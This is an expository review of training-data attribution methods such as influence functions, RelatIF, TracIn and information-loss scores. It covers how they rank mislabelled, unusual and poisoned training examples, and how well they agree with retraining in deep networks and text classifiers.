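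When few labels are wrong, a clean-up may remove more correct examples than mislabelled ones. In *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) corrupted 5% of the images in CIFAR-10, mostly by changing their labels, and tested an automatic cleaning method. Even its most cautious version removed about 10% of the clean images, or roughly two clean images for every corrupted one. Hard-to-learn clean images contributed most to such mistakes when corruption was rare and hardly at all when it was severe, though the estimates depended on the threshold the researchers chose for "hard".

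Deletion can also fail to help. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) applied three detection methods to records of 870,514 apps. The label records whether an app disappeared from the store, but the researchers wanted to predict whether it had broken the store's rules, so they treated a mismatch between the two as label noise. Removing the flagged apps never improved the model, and its performance worsened as more were removed. But the test labels had the same fault as the training labels, so a model that got better at recognising rule-breaking might not have scored higher.

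On images with many wrong labels, a more selective method did much better. Removing the examples flagged in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* raised accuracy by an average of 11.6 percentage points across 22 combinations of dataset and network, with the largest gains where 60% of the labels were wrong. When all the labels were correct, the method flagged at most 1.2% of the examples, and removing them changed accuracy by no more than 0.13 points. It flags an example only if another label fits the example's gradient pattern better, so it does not flag examples merely for being unusual. Even so, about a quarter of the examples it removed from a set of food photographs with labels from the web were correctly labelled.

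Feldman's argument that useful and useless examples look the same applies to a learner that has only the training set. A person looking at the photographs can usually tell a poodle in a coat from a sheep mislabelled "dog". The developer can then correct the sheep's label and keep the poodle in the training set.

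## Does correcting for large gradients give a better explanation?

A list of photographs that the model merely fits badly does little to help a developer explain one error. To correct for this, the developer can divide each influence score by a measure of the training example's overall effect. These normalised influence scores produce lists that are more specific to the test input, but they no longer estimate what happens when the developer removes an example.

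### A limit on side effects

Barshan and colleagues derived their method, RelatIF, by looking for the training example that could change the test loss most if the parameters could move only a small distance δ, instead of giving every example the same extra weight.

Changing the weight of example z by ε moves the parameters by about ε‖H⁻¹∇L(z)‖, where the double bars stand for length. The largest permitted change in weight is therefore δ/‖H⁻¹∇L(z)‖. Multiplying this by the influence gives the largest possible change in the test loss, and since δ is the same for every example, the ranking depends only on the size of

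I(z, t) / ‖H⁻¹∇L(z)‖

A second version limits the expected squared change in the model's losses instead of the distance the parameters move. It divides by the square root of the size of the self-influence:

I(z, t) / √|I(z, z)|

Raw influence is the projection of the parameter shift caused by z onto the test gradient, so a very long shift gets a high score even if most of it points elsewhere. RelatIF uses the cosine of the angle between the shift and the gradient, which doesn't depend on the shift's length. The second version also uses a cosine, but measures the angle after rescaling by the curvature.

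In logistic regression, the training residual appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The table applies the second formula to the white dog and the newborn lamb, and adds a mislabelled sheep that closely resembles the test photograph. It assumes that each training photograph has a similarity of 1 to itself, and leaves out the test residual, which doesn't affect the order.

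| Training photograph, labelled "dog" | Similarity | Residual | Raw score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White dog | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.9 |
| Newborn lamb | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| Sheep on a similar hillside | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.8 |

After normalisation, the dog scores nine times as high as the lamb, as intended. But the mislabelled hillside sheep also drops below the dog, although, judging by the raw scores, removing the sheep would change the test loss 42 times as much as removing the dog. If the training set contains 100 such dogs, the sheep falls to 101st place. This ranking is partly justified, because the 100 dogs have a larger combined raw score than the sheep (1.8 against 0.76), but it is a poor guide to which single photograph to remove or relabel first.

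This happens because RelatIF lets the weight of a well-fitted example change much more than the weight of a badly fitted one. Here the dog's weight may change almost 48 times as much as the lamb's, so the method in effect compares removing one lamb photograph with removing about 48 dog photographs. That comparison makes sense if the model learned from many similar dog photographs together, but it doesn't measure the effect of deleting just one.

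Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, derive the same cancellation for any model with a single output, and conclude that RelatIF doesn't depend on the training label. This is true of the score's size, but its sign does depend on the label. With the model held fixed, correcting the label of the hillside sheep would change the example from harmful to helpful but leave the size of its normalised score the same.

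### More varied lists

Barshan and colleagues compared raw influence with RelatIF on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They selected the five most helpful training images for each test image, making 50,000 selections in total. Raw influence selected only 4,869 different training images, each about ten times on average, while RelatIF selected about 26,400, each about twice. The average probability the model assigned to the selected images' recorded labels also rose, from 0.51 with raw influence to about 0.91 with RelatIF. In a logistic regression on handwritten digits, the average probability for the top-ranked training image rose from 0.17 to 0.93.

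These figures show that RelatIF stops returning the same badly fitted images for every test image, but not that it returns the right ones. Picking five training images at random for each test image would give more distinct images than RelatIF does, about 31,600 among the 50,000 picks.

The examples are better evidence that the lists are specific. For the surname Vasyukov, raw influence had listed misclassified Russian names, while RelatIF returned Gasyukov, Tsayukov, Tzarakov, Tzayukov, Haryukov and Tsarakov. All six end in "kov", and the model classifies them all correctly. RelatIF also does more than search for similar pixels. On CIFAR-10, only 2.6% to 5.6% of the images it selected were among the test image's nearest neighbours by pixel values.

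Barshan and colleagues intended these lists mainly for people who use a model's predictions. They accept that a developer may need high-loss examples when debugging, and suggest that someone with suspect data may want to see both lists.

### What happens when the top example is removed

The same paper reports a retraining test. For each of 100 randomly chosen test digits, the researchers removed the training digit that each method ranked as most helpful, retrained the logistic regression with the same random seed, and measured what changed. The last column gives the square root of the sum of the squared changes in loss across all training examples.

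| How the removed digit was chosen | Rise in test loss | Distance the parameters moved | Change in training losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw influence | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| RelatIF, limit on parameters | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| RelatIF, limit on losses | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

Removing the example chosen by raw influence raised the test loss slightly more than removing RelatIF's choice, but the standard errors of 0.0023 to 0.0028 are large enough that the difference could be chance. Removing raw influence's choice had much clearer side effects, moving the parameters about ten times as far. The outliers at the top of raw influence lists did affect the test digit, so they are not purely an artefact, but they also affected many other digits.

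The effect was also small. A rise of 0.0106 in the loss lowers a probability of 0.90 to about 0.89. A fall of the same size for the hillside sheep would raise the probability of "sheep" from 0.0300 to 0.0303, far too little to correct the error.

RelatIF's advantage is less certain when measured digit by digit. Barshan and colleagues divided the change in test loss by the movement of the parameters for each test digit. This ratio averaged 0.46 for RelatIF with the limit on parameters and 0.31 for raw influence, with standard errors of 0.23 and 0.17. The test also provides little evidence about errors, because the researchers removed helpful examples and the model classified about 92% of test digits correctly.

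### A group with almost no loss

Removing one example at a time can't reveal causes that work as a group, and Hammoudeh and Lowd designed an experiment around this weakness. They added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane" to 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs and airplanes, then trained 30 networks to tell the two classes apart. Networks trained only on the photographs classified handwritten digits almost at random, but networks also trained on the zeros classified every test zero as an airplane, so the zeros as a group determined the prediction.

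The standard methods still mostly missed the zeros. None consistently ranked zeros among the five most influential training examples for a test zero, and influence functions ranked frogs highest. The networks learned the zeros' label easily because the zeros look very different from the photographs and very similar to one another. The loss on the zeros was usually several orders of magnitude lower than on the photographs, and their gradients were correspondingly small.

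Hammoudeh and Lowd's correction is to replace each gradient with a gradient of length 1 that points in the same direction. Applied to TracIn, it gives a sum of cosines over the saved checkpoints:

Σ η · cos(∇L(z), ∇L(t))

where η is the step size at each checkpoint. Rescaling the test gradient matters here too, because otherwise the checkpoints at which the test loss was high would dominate the sum. With this correction, the five highest-ranked examples were consistently zeros for every method they tested. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how near the top of the list the zeros appeared, improved by a factor of up to 25.

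Removing any one of the zeros would probably have changed nothing, as with the forty sheep in the "dog" folder. The raw scores may therefore have been accurate for each zero, but they were poor at identifying the group that explained the prediction.

Unlike RelatIF, the correction for influence functions divides by the length of the training gradient before the inverse Hessian is applied. It therefore removes the effect of a large residual but not the extra weight that the inverse Hessian gives to rare features. It also needs less computation, because RelatIF requires a separate Hessian calculation for every training example.

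A single length for the whole gradient can hide differences between layers. In one of Hammoudeh and Lowd's networks, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the test gradient's length, so they also tried rescaling each layer's gradient separately.

To test the correction on ordinary images, they trained networks on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and chose test images that the networks misclassified 10% to 20% of the time. For each test image, they removed the highest-ranked training images, trained 20 new networks, and counted how many misclassified it. Rescaled scores did at least as well as the originals at every removal size, and rescaling by layer did best except when they removed a large share of the data. Influence and TracIn scores, both original and rescaled, beat random removal. This is good causal evidence, but it only covers groups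 of training images that supported a usually correct answer.

They came closest to testing confident errors with deliberate attacks on the training data. In one set of spoken digits, some recordings began with a short burst of white noise and were labelled as the next digit up, so that the network would make the same mistake on any new recording with the noise. The rescaled TracIn scores identified the altered recordings almost perfectly. Gradient size alone would not have done so, because some clean recordings had larger gradients than any of the altered ones.

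### Plausible lists and causal ones

Many comparisons of attribution methods don't involve retraining. *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) proposed two simpler tests for explanations that justify a prediction by showing similar training examples. In the identical class test, the highest-ranked training example must have the label that the model predicted. In the identical subclass test, researchers randomly merge the original classes into two large ones, train a model on these, and check whether the highest-ranked example comes from the same original class as the test input.

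They ran the tests on two image, two text and two tabular datasets. The table gives the average share of test inputs for which each method passed.

| Score | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| RelatIF | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Product of gradients | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Hanawa and colleagues traced the failures to a few training examples with extremely large gradients, which the influence function selected for test inputs of many different classes. This agrees with Barshan and colleagues' findings. But RelatIF's average combines results that varied widely between datasets. It passed the identical class test at least 96% of the time on both text datasets, but only 12% or 13% of the time on CIFAR-10, where choosing at random would give about 10%. The cosine of gradients passed at least 99% of the time on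 the same images. The main difference between the two methods is the inverse Hessian, so either the matrix itself or errors in estimating it probably caused RelatIF's poor results on CIFAR-10.

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of gradients, and explain its success with logistic regression, where it splits into two parts:

cos(r_t, r) · cos(x_t, x)

Here r_t and r are the lists of residuals for the test input and the training example, and x_t and x are the inputs. The first part can be negative only when the two labels differ, so the score favours examples with the predicted label.

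That is also the main reason to doubt what the identical class test measures. A method that returned a random training photograph labelled "dog" for every prediction of "dog" would get a perfect score without identifying what caused any of the predictions. An accurate method can even lose points. In Koh and Liang's model of handwritten digits, for example, some 7s were harmful for a test 7, and by the same calculation some 1s could be helpful. Tailor and colleagues treat the preference for the same class as a bias, and in their removal test they let every method choose only from the test input's class.

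Hanawa and colleagues describe these two tests as minimal requirements for plausibility, not as ways to identify causes. An explanation is plausible if it convinces the person who reads it, and they argue that people who see an obviously irrelevant example may stop trusting an accurate model. They test faithfulness separately, by checking whether a score changes when a randomly initialised model replaces the trained one. All the gradient-based scores passed, but passing only shows that a score depends on the model.

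The plausibility tests are of some use even when the aim is to find causes. If the same few images top the list for every test input, the list can't explain why the model got a particular one wrong, so failing the tests in this way is a useful warning. Passing them is weak evidence of causation, though, and passing the identical class test is almost none. The subclass test is harder to pass by construction, but it uses only correctly classified inputs, so it provides no evidence about errors.

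The cosine of gradients still keeps some useful information about wrong labels. The table compares the residuals of the three training images labelled "dog" in the earlier dog, sheep and cat example with those of the hillside sheep.

| Training image | Product of residuals | Cosine of residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep filed under "dog" | −1.82 | −1.00 |
| Dalmatian | −0.03 | −0.86 |
| Overexposed dog, classified as a cat | −0.91 | −0.50 |

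If all three images have equally similar features, the mislabelled sheep stays at the top, because its residuals involve exactly the two classes that the model confused, and the overexposed dog drops below the dalmatian. But the sheep's lead over the dalmatian shrinks from a factor of about 60 to less than 1.2, so a dalmatian with features only slightly more similar to the test image's would rank above it. Bacha and George's score was this same cosine, which may partly explain why a correctly labelled dalmatian could appear so high on their list.

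### Credit for reducing uncertainty

Tailor and colleagues leave the loss out of the score altogether. They measure how much more uncertain the model's output for a test input would become if a group of training examples were missing. They call this the information loss, and for the kind of model they use it equals

½ ln(v₋ₛ / v)

where v is the variance of the output when the model has all the training data, and v₋ₛ is the variance without the group S.

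An ordinary trained network gives one fixed output for each input and no variance, so Tailor and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every output a mean and a variance. Two inputs count as similar if small changes to the network's parameters affect their outputs in similar ways. Tailor and colleagues also treat classification as regression, so the variance depends on the training inputs but not on their labels. A photograph of a sheep therefore gets the same score and rank whether it is correctly labelled "sheep" or mislabelled "dog".

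The method also handles copies better than adding up individual scores does. Suppose k identical photographs are the only evidence about an output, and the variance is 1 without any of them and 1/(1 + k) with all k. If there is one photograph, removing it loses 0.35 units of information. If there are ten, removing one loses only 0.05, but removing all ten loses 1.20, about 25 times as much. A group's score can therefore be large even when removing any single member would have little effect.

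For a single example, the information loss formula resembles RelatIF, but the two treat unusual inputs differently. RelatIF lowers the score of a training example when the model's output for it is uncertain, while information loss raises it. If the poodle in the woollen coat is one of the few training photographs that provide any information about the test input, information loss gives it a higher score.

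Tailor and colleagues tested the method on errors with a known cause. They added a small black-and-white pattern to the corner of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and labelled each of these images as the next class. The trained model then nearly always mislabelled test images with the pattern. For each of 100 such test images, the researchers counted how many of the 50 altered training images from the same original class ranked in the top 50.

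| Score | Share of the 50 images found |
|---|---|
| Information loss | 100% |
| Similarity of last-layer features | 98.5% |
| Influence function | 5.8% |
| TRAK | 0.9% |
| Product of gradients | 1.0% |
| Random order | 1.1% |

Neither of the successful methods in the table depends on how badly the model fits a training example. The network had presumably learned the wrong labels by the end of training, so the altered images would have had small gradients, as the handwritten zeros did. The influence function often placed at least one altered image near the top, but a developer relying on it would have missed most of the others. The comparison used only the final network and did not include RelatIF or Hammoudeh and Lowd's rescaled scores. Feature similarity did almost as well as information loss, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer the more complicated method for finding a pattern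 this distinctive.

A second experiment tested whether removing the highest-ranked images would turn correct predictions into errors. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the information-based scores caused clearly more errors than any other method. On CIFAR-10 they caused only slightly more errors than TRAK, and on a text task the influence function tended to do better when few examples were removed.

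Unlike RelatIF, information loss has no sign. It can find the training photographs that matter most for the hillside sheep, but it doesn't indicate whether they made "dog" or "sheep" more likely. Since the score also doesn't use the labels, the developer would have to check each photograph against its label to find the sheep labelled "dog".

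## Can the scores be trusted in deep networks?

Dividing an influence score by the length of a gradient doesn't help if the score is inaccurate. Koh and Liang showed by retraining that influence functions are accurate for logistic regression. In deep networks, influence estimates agree much less well with retraining, and researchers dispute whether the error is in the formula or in the comparison.

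### Three assumptions

The influence function is exact only under three conditions, and deep networks strain all of them.

The first is a convex loss, which has a single lowest point. A deep network's loss has many low points, and the one training reaches can depend on the starting parameters. The loss can also have zero or negative curvature in some directions, so the Hessian may have no inverse without damping.

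The second condition is that training has reached the lowest point, where the average gradient is zero. Developers often stop earlier, so further training changes the predictions even if nobody removes an example. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, trained an ImageNet classifier for two more passes through the complete training set. The loss on one test photograph fell by 0.679 and the loss on another rose by 0.066. Changes of this size can easily hide the effect of removing one of the 1.2 million training photographs.

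The third is that the change must be very small, because the formula extends a straight line from the trained parameters. Removing one of 10,000 examples changes its weight by only 0.0001, but the parameters can still move far where the loss is nearly flat. In a direction where the training gradient is 1 and the curvature is 0.0001, the predicted shift is 1/(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1, which is large for most network parameters.

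### Comparisons with retraining

Basu and colleagues started with the Iris dataset, whose measurements of 150 flowers from three species are few enough to calculate the Hessian exactly. They removed influential training flowers one at a time, continued training from the existing parameters, and compared the predicted and actual changes in loss for the test flower with the highest loss. The rank correlation was 0.97 for a small network trained with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

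They then tested larger networks on images. For each network, they chose the test image with the highest loss and one with a middling loss, then retrained the network without each of the 40 most influential training images in turn. The table gives some of the rank correlations.

| Data | Network | Highest loss | Middling loss | Highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
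| | VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| | ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG13 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| | ResNet18 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| | ResNet50 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The first column of correlations is the most relevant to confident errors, and its values are usually higher than those in the second. But each figure comes from a single test image. When Basu and colleagues tried several test images with the small network on a tenth of MNIST, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92, so some of the differences in the table may reflect the choice of image. On ImageNet, the correlations for two test photographs were both below 0.15.

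Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network and found no significant effect of width or depth. They suspect that the earlier trends came from too little repetition. But unlike the original experiment, theirs retrained only the top layer and chose the training examples by their loss, and either change could have hidden an effect of depth. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they also found that accuracy fell sharply in larger networks.

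Their other objections concern the method of comparison. Rank correlation ignores the size of the effects. They show two cases with a correlation of about 0.85, but the predicted changes match the real ones in the first and are far off in the second. Scores like those in the second case can still help a developer choose which image to inspect first, but not determine whether removing it would correct the error. Continuing training from the trained parameters is also a doubtful substitute for training from scratch. In their MNIST network, the test loss fluctuated during this extra training, which suggests that the network had left its original minimum.

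Epifano and colleagues conclude that the poor results may come from flaws in the tests, and so don't prove the scores inaccurate. That is fair, but flawed tests would make the good results doubtful as well.

### The question that influence functions answer

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement with leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

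1. **Warm-start gap.** Leave-one-out retraining starts from scratch, while the formula describes a shift from the trained parameters. With many low points, the two can end in different places.
2. **Proximity gap.** Damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters. Ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
3. **Non-convergence gap.** If training stopped early, retraining also improves the fit to all the other examples. The formula leaves this out.
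4. **Linearisation error.** The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
5. **Solver error.** The Hessian of a large network is too big to invert, so developers approximate the result.

Bae and colleagues trained a range of models, ran 20 trials on each, deleting one random training example per trial, and measured how much each of the five parts changed the model's outputs. All five were small in logistic regression. In the neural networks, the first three dominated, and the last two were mostly at least ten times smaller. The researchers call the first three "gaps" rather than "errors" because these arise from asking a different question.

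They then defined a new target that leaves out the three gaps, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If θₛ is the trained parameters, the PBRF gives the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θₛ) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

The first term measures how far the predictions on the training examples have moved from those of the trained network. For a classifier, minimizing it amounts to training on the network's own probabilities instead of the recorded labels. The second term decreases as the loss on z, the example under study, rises, and the third keeps the parameters close to their trained values. The network's predictions therefore stay close to what they were, while it fits z less well.

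The table gives the rank correlation between influence scores and three kinds of actual change in test loss on MNIST.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

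The individual figures are rough because they rest on so few deletions, and the deleted images were chosen at random, not taken from the top of a list. Still, the difference between the first and last columns is too large and too regular to be chance. Unlike Basu and colleagues, Bae and colleagues found no strong link between depth and any of the five parts, but both groups agree that weight decay helps. Bae and colleagues also found that the linearisation error rose sharply as they removed more examples at once, which makes it harder to estimate the joint effect of a group such as forty mislabelled sheep.

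The PBRF also explains why a memorised label scores so low. In a two-class model, the parts of the formula that involve z's own prediction add up to r · s/n plus a constant, where r is the residual of z in the trained network and s is the log-odds of z's recorded label after the change. The pull away from the label is therefore proportional to r, which is almost zero once the network has memorised the label.

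### "This mislabelled image caused the error"

Suppose the sheep mislabelled "dog" has a high harmful score for the hillside sheep. If the score is a good estimate of the PBRF, making the present network fit the wrong label slightly less closely, with its other predictions held nearly fixed, would lower the loss on "sheep" for the hillside image. This doesn't show that the network would have recognised the hillside sheep if the mislabelled image had never been in the training set. As with the dalmatian, the network might have learned the same mistake from other images. Even if a network trained without that image got the test image right, the reason might be that training ended at a different low point.

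Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for most uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled examples. That seems right when a reviewer only needs a ranking of examples to check, but a claim about what caused an error needs a comparison with a model trained without the example, which the PBRF does not provide. The essay *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out* discusses these results and recommends using the scores to form hypotheses about the effects of changing a dataset, because there is little evidence that they predict those effects reliably. A reader commented on the essay that learning an example and later unlearning it is not the same as never having learned it.

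### Lists that change from run to run

Two networks trained on the same data can also produce different lists. Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small networks on 1,000 images to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They varied the starting parameters, the order of the data or the batch size. For each of 200 test images, they then compared the scores between pairs of runs. "Overlap" is the share of the top 10% of training images that two runs had in common. Chance alone would give about 10%.

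| Method | Rank correlation, new starting parameters | Overlap | Rank correlation, new data order | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 19% | 0.05 | 17% |
| Influence function | 0.01 | 26% | 0.07 | 33% |
| TracIn | 0.83 | 56% | 0.95 | 79% |
| Representer points | 0.91 | 62% | 0.98 | 84% |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.87 | 55% | 0.96 | 71% |

Changing the batch size gave a similar pattern. Karthikeyan and Søgaard call all of these methods extremely sensitive, which seems too strong for the last three. Even so, changing only the starting parameters replaced nearly half of the images at the top of a TracIn list.

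The first row matters more, because researchers judge the other methods against leave-one-out retraining, and here its results barely agreed between runs. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) tested every pair of training and test images in small subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 to see whether the leave-one-out effect stood out from the variation between runs. When the runs had different starting parameters, the average p-value was 0.33 for MNIST and 0.69 for CIFAR-10, so for most pairs the effect didn't stand out. Pairs with a consistent effect were rare. Feldman and Zhang's near-duplicates are probably of this kind, since their effects showed up in averages over thousands of networks.

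Karthikeyan and Søgaard suggest averaging the scores over several runs, which makes them more stable. But the error to be explained may occur in only one network, and an average can miss other important effects. In a small regression task in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) found that removing one training point hardly changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary far more between runs. They also derive influence functions without assuming a convex loss, as an approximation to how the whole range of possible trained networks shifts when the training data change. This better justifies using the formula in deep learning, but doesn't make the result of any single retraining run predictable.

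### Influence as a hypothesis test

*f-INE* defines influence in a way that accounts for variation between training runs. Suppose we train many networks with a given example and many without it, and record each network's loss on the test input. The example is influential if someone who sees only one of these losses can usually tell whether that network was trained with the example. When the two groups of losses look alike, the effect of removing the example can't be distinguished from chance.

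Such a guess can go wrong in two ways. Let α be the probability of concluding that the example was absent when it was present, and β the probability of the opposite mistake. The score is

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If α is 5% and β is 20%, μ is about 2.5. If β is 95%, the guess is no better than chance and μ is 0. The sign of the score shows the direction of the effect.

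In general, one number can't rank examples when training is random. *f-INE* compares an example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1 points with one whose removal raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs. The average effect is the same, but a developer who will retrain only once should remove the first, while one who will retrain many times and keep the best network should remove the second. The paper proves that the single number μ is enough to rank examples if training consists of very many similar steps, because the distributions of results with and without an example then differ like two bell curves of equal width.

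Estimating μ directly would take hundreds of training runs, so the method takes its measurements during a single run. After each pass through the data, it calculates the product of the test gradient with the gradients of a random batch that includes the training example, and does the same for a batch without it. It then measures how well a threshold separates the two sets of products. In a test with the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the scores varied 64% less between three training runs than those of LESS, a method related to TracIn.

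The shortcut's scores are more repeatable but less closely tied to the definition, because the network trains on the example throughout and the method never tests a network trained without it. A high score is therefore not the result of a retraining test. The method also reports the largest value of μ over all thresholds, which will tend to overstate weak effects.

### Errors that build up during training

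Methods that follow the course of training do not assume that training has finished. In *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of these methods with almost no random variation. They removed an example from a single training step, repeated all the later steps with the same batches, and compared the change in loss with the methods' estimates.

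The largest avoidable error came from using a formula for the wrong optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Existing formulas assume plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but most modern networks use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales each parameter's step. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW and compared it with the SGD formula on networks trained with AdamW. The table gives some of the rank correlations between each formula's estimates and the true changes.

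| Network | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. This error grows with the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and with the number of steps remaining, because small errors accumulate. For examples removed near the end of training, the AdamW formula ranked the images within a batch almost perfectly. Estimates for early steps were much worse, which is a problem if a wrong label learned early affects what the network learns later.

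Deng and colleagues did not test TracIn, which may well do worse because it assumes plain gradient descent and ignores how later steps alter the effect of earlier ones. Their standard, removing an example from one step, is narrower than leave-one-out retraining because the example can still affect the network in every other pass through the data.

### Stable lists

High-loss examples might stay at the top while the rest of the list changes. The best evidence is in *Make Every Example Count*, where Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023) ranked training examples for a question-answering model and a translation model by self-influence. They trained each model twice, changing the batch size, data order and starting parameters. The rank correlation between the two runs was 0.73 to 0.95, and 41% to 88% of the examples in the top tenth stayed there. When they changed the size or design of the question-answering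 model, the correlation fell to between 0.29 and 0.63.

These rankings are far more stable than those from Karthikeyan and Søgaard's influence functions, though the models and approximations also differed. Self-influence should be more stable anyway, because it doesn't depend on a separate test gradient whose direction can change from run to run. The evidence is only indirect for lists that explain a particular error. Karthikeyan and Søgaard found a rank correlation near zero between runs but an overlap of 26% to 33%. This would be expected if some examples always have large scores that change sign from run to run, but they did not check whether those examples had high losses.

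A training example can rank first in every run because its residual is large, even if its similarity to the test example is low. Suppose the lamb's residual is always 0.95 and its similarity to the hillside sheep varies between 0.05 and 0.15, so its score varies between about 0.05 and 0.14. If 100 white dogs have residuals of 0.02 and similarities between 0.5 and 0.9, their scores vary between 0.010 and 0.018. The lamb comes first every time, while the dogs change places below it. Repeating the calculation confirms only that the network fits the lamb badly, and removing the lamb might not change the prediction.

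An example can also rank high consistently even if its score is sensitive to small changes in the training data. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, prove that an example's leverage limits how far such changes can move its scores. Unusual examples have high leverage, so this limit is loosest for them, but they will stay at the top of the ranking if their scores are far enough above the rest.

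A method can be more stable than the effect it is meant to estimate. In an experiment on the digits, Nguyen and colleagues found an average p-value of 0.003 for the cosine of gradients and 0.33 for leave-one-out retraining, where a lower value means greater stability. They regard this as overconfidence and advise caution with any method that is stable when the true effect is not.

Bejan and colleagues also compared a stable self-influence ranking with human judgements, using 205 question-answering examples that experts had checked. None of the mislabelled ones ranked in the top fifth, although examples whose labels had been deliberately changed mostly ranked in the top 30%. The ranking used the network's last layers, for which about 87% of the top tenth stayed the same between runs.

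## Does the same happen in text classifiers?

Attribution methods also rank mislabelled and unusual examples highest for text classifiers, as they did for Koh and Liang's spam filter and Barshan and colleagues' surname classifier. Most text classifiers now start from a language model such as BERT, already trained on a huge collection of unlabelled text. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of labelled sentences. Attribution methods usually score only these sentences, so they can't trace an error back to the unlabelled text.

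Text labels are also often matters of judgement, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a comment is rude or toxic. In the search questions that Bejan and colleagues used, about 33% of the recorded answers were debatable and 16% were wrong. A single word can also appear in thousands of otherwise unrelated sentences, so a model can learn a misleading pattern from examples that are all correctly labelled.

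### A comment with a doubtful label

In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a small BERT model on 50,000 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. One test comment is written as if it came from Wikipedia's staff, insults an administrator and tells him to kill himself. It is labelled "non-toxic". The paper doesn't give the model's prediction, but a good model would probably classify the comment as toxic, which would count as an error in the evaluation.

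The table describes the training comments that two versions of TracIn ranked highest for this test comment. One version uses only the network's last layer, and the other uses only the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word in the first layer. "Helpful" and "harmful" are relative to the recorded label, "non-toxic".

| Layer | Effect | Training comment | Recorded label |
|---|---|---|---|
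| Last | Helpful | A barely legible, abusive rant | Non-toxic |
| | Helpful | A complaint about the reader's incompetence | Non-toxic |
| | Harmful | An attack on an unhelpful administrator | Toxic |
| | Harmful | An insult to someone who posts warnings | Toxic |
| Word embeddings | Helpful | A remark about the reader's politics | Non-toxic |
| | Helpful | A prediction that a manga will "kill" | Non-toxic |
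| | Harmful | An invitation to the reader to kill themselves | Toxic |
| | Harmful | Repeated threats to block, ban and kill | Toxic |

The last-layer version returned the same two helpful comments, in the opposite order, for a long and unrelated comment about an editing dispute, so a developer can learn little from them about either test comment. A developer might still take the abusive rant for an important discovery because it looks mislabelled.

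The word-embedding version found two harmful comments that are much more relevant, and both are correctly labelled. If the model did classify the test comment as toxic, they are a plausible reason, and the test comment's label needs correcting. Deleting the two training comments might make the model predict the recorded label, but only by making it worse at recognising abuse.

### Which layer to use

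Yeh and colleagues found that the last-layer scores depended more on how badly the model fitted a training comment than on its similarity to the test comment. On average, 49 of the 100 comments with the highest last-layer scores were also in the top 100 by the loss factor alone, while only 22 were in the top 100 by similarity alone. One training comment was among the 20 most helpful or 20 most harmful for 39 of 40 test comments.

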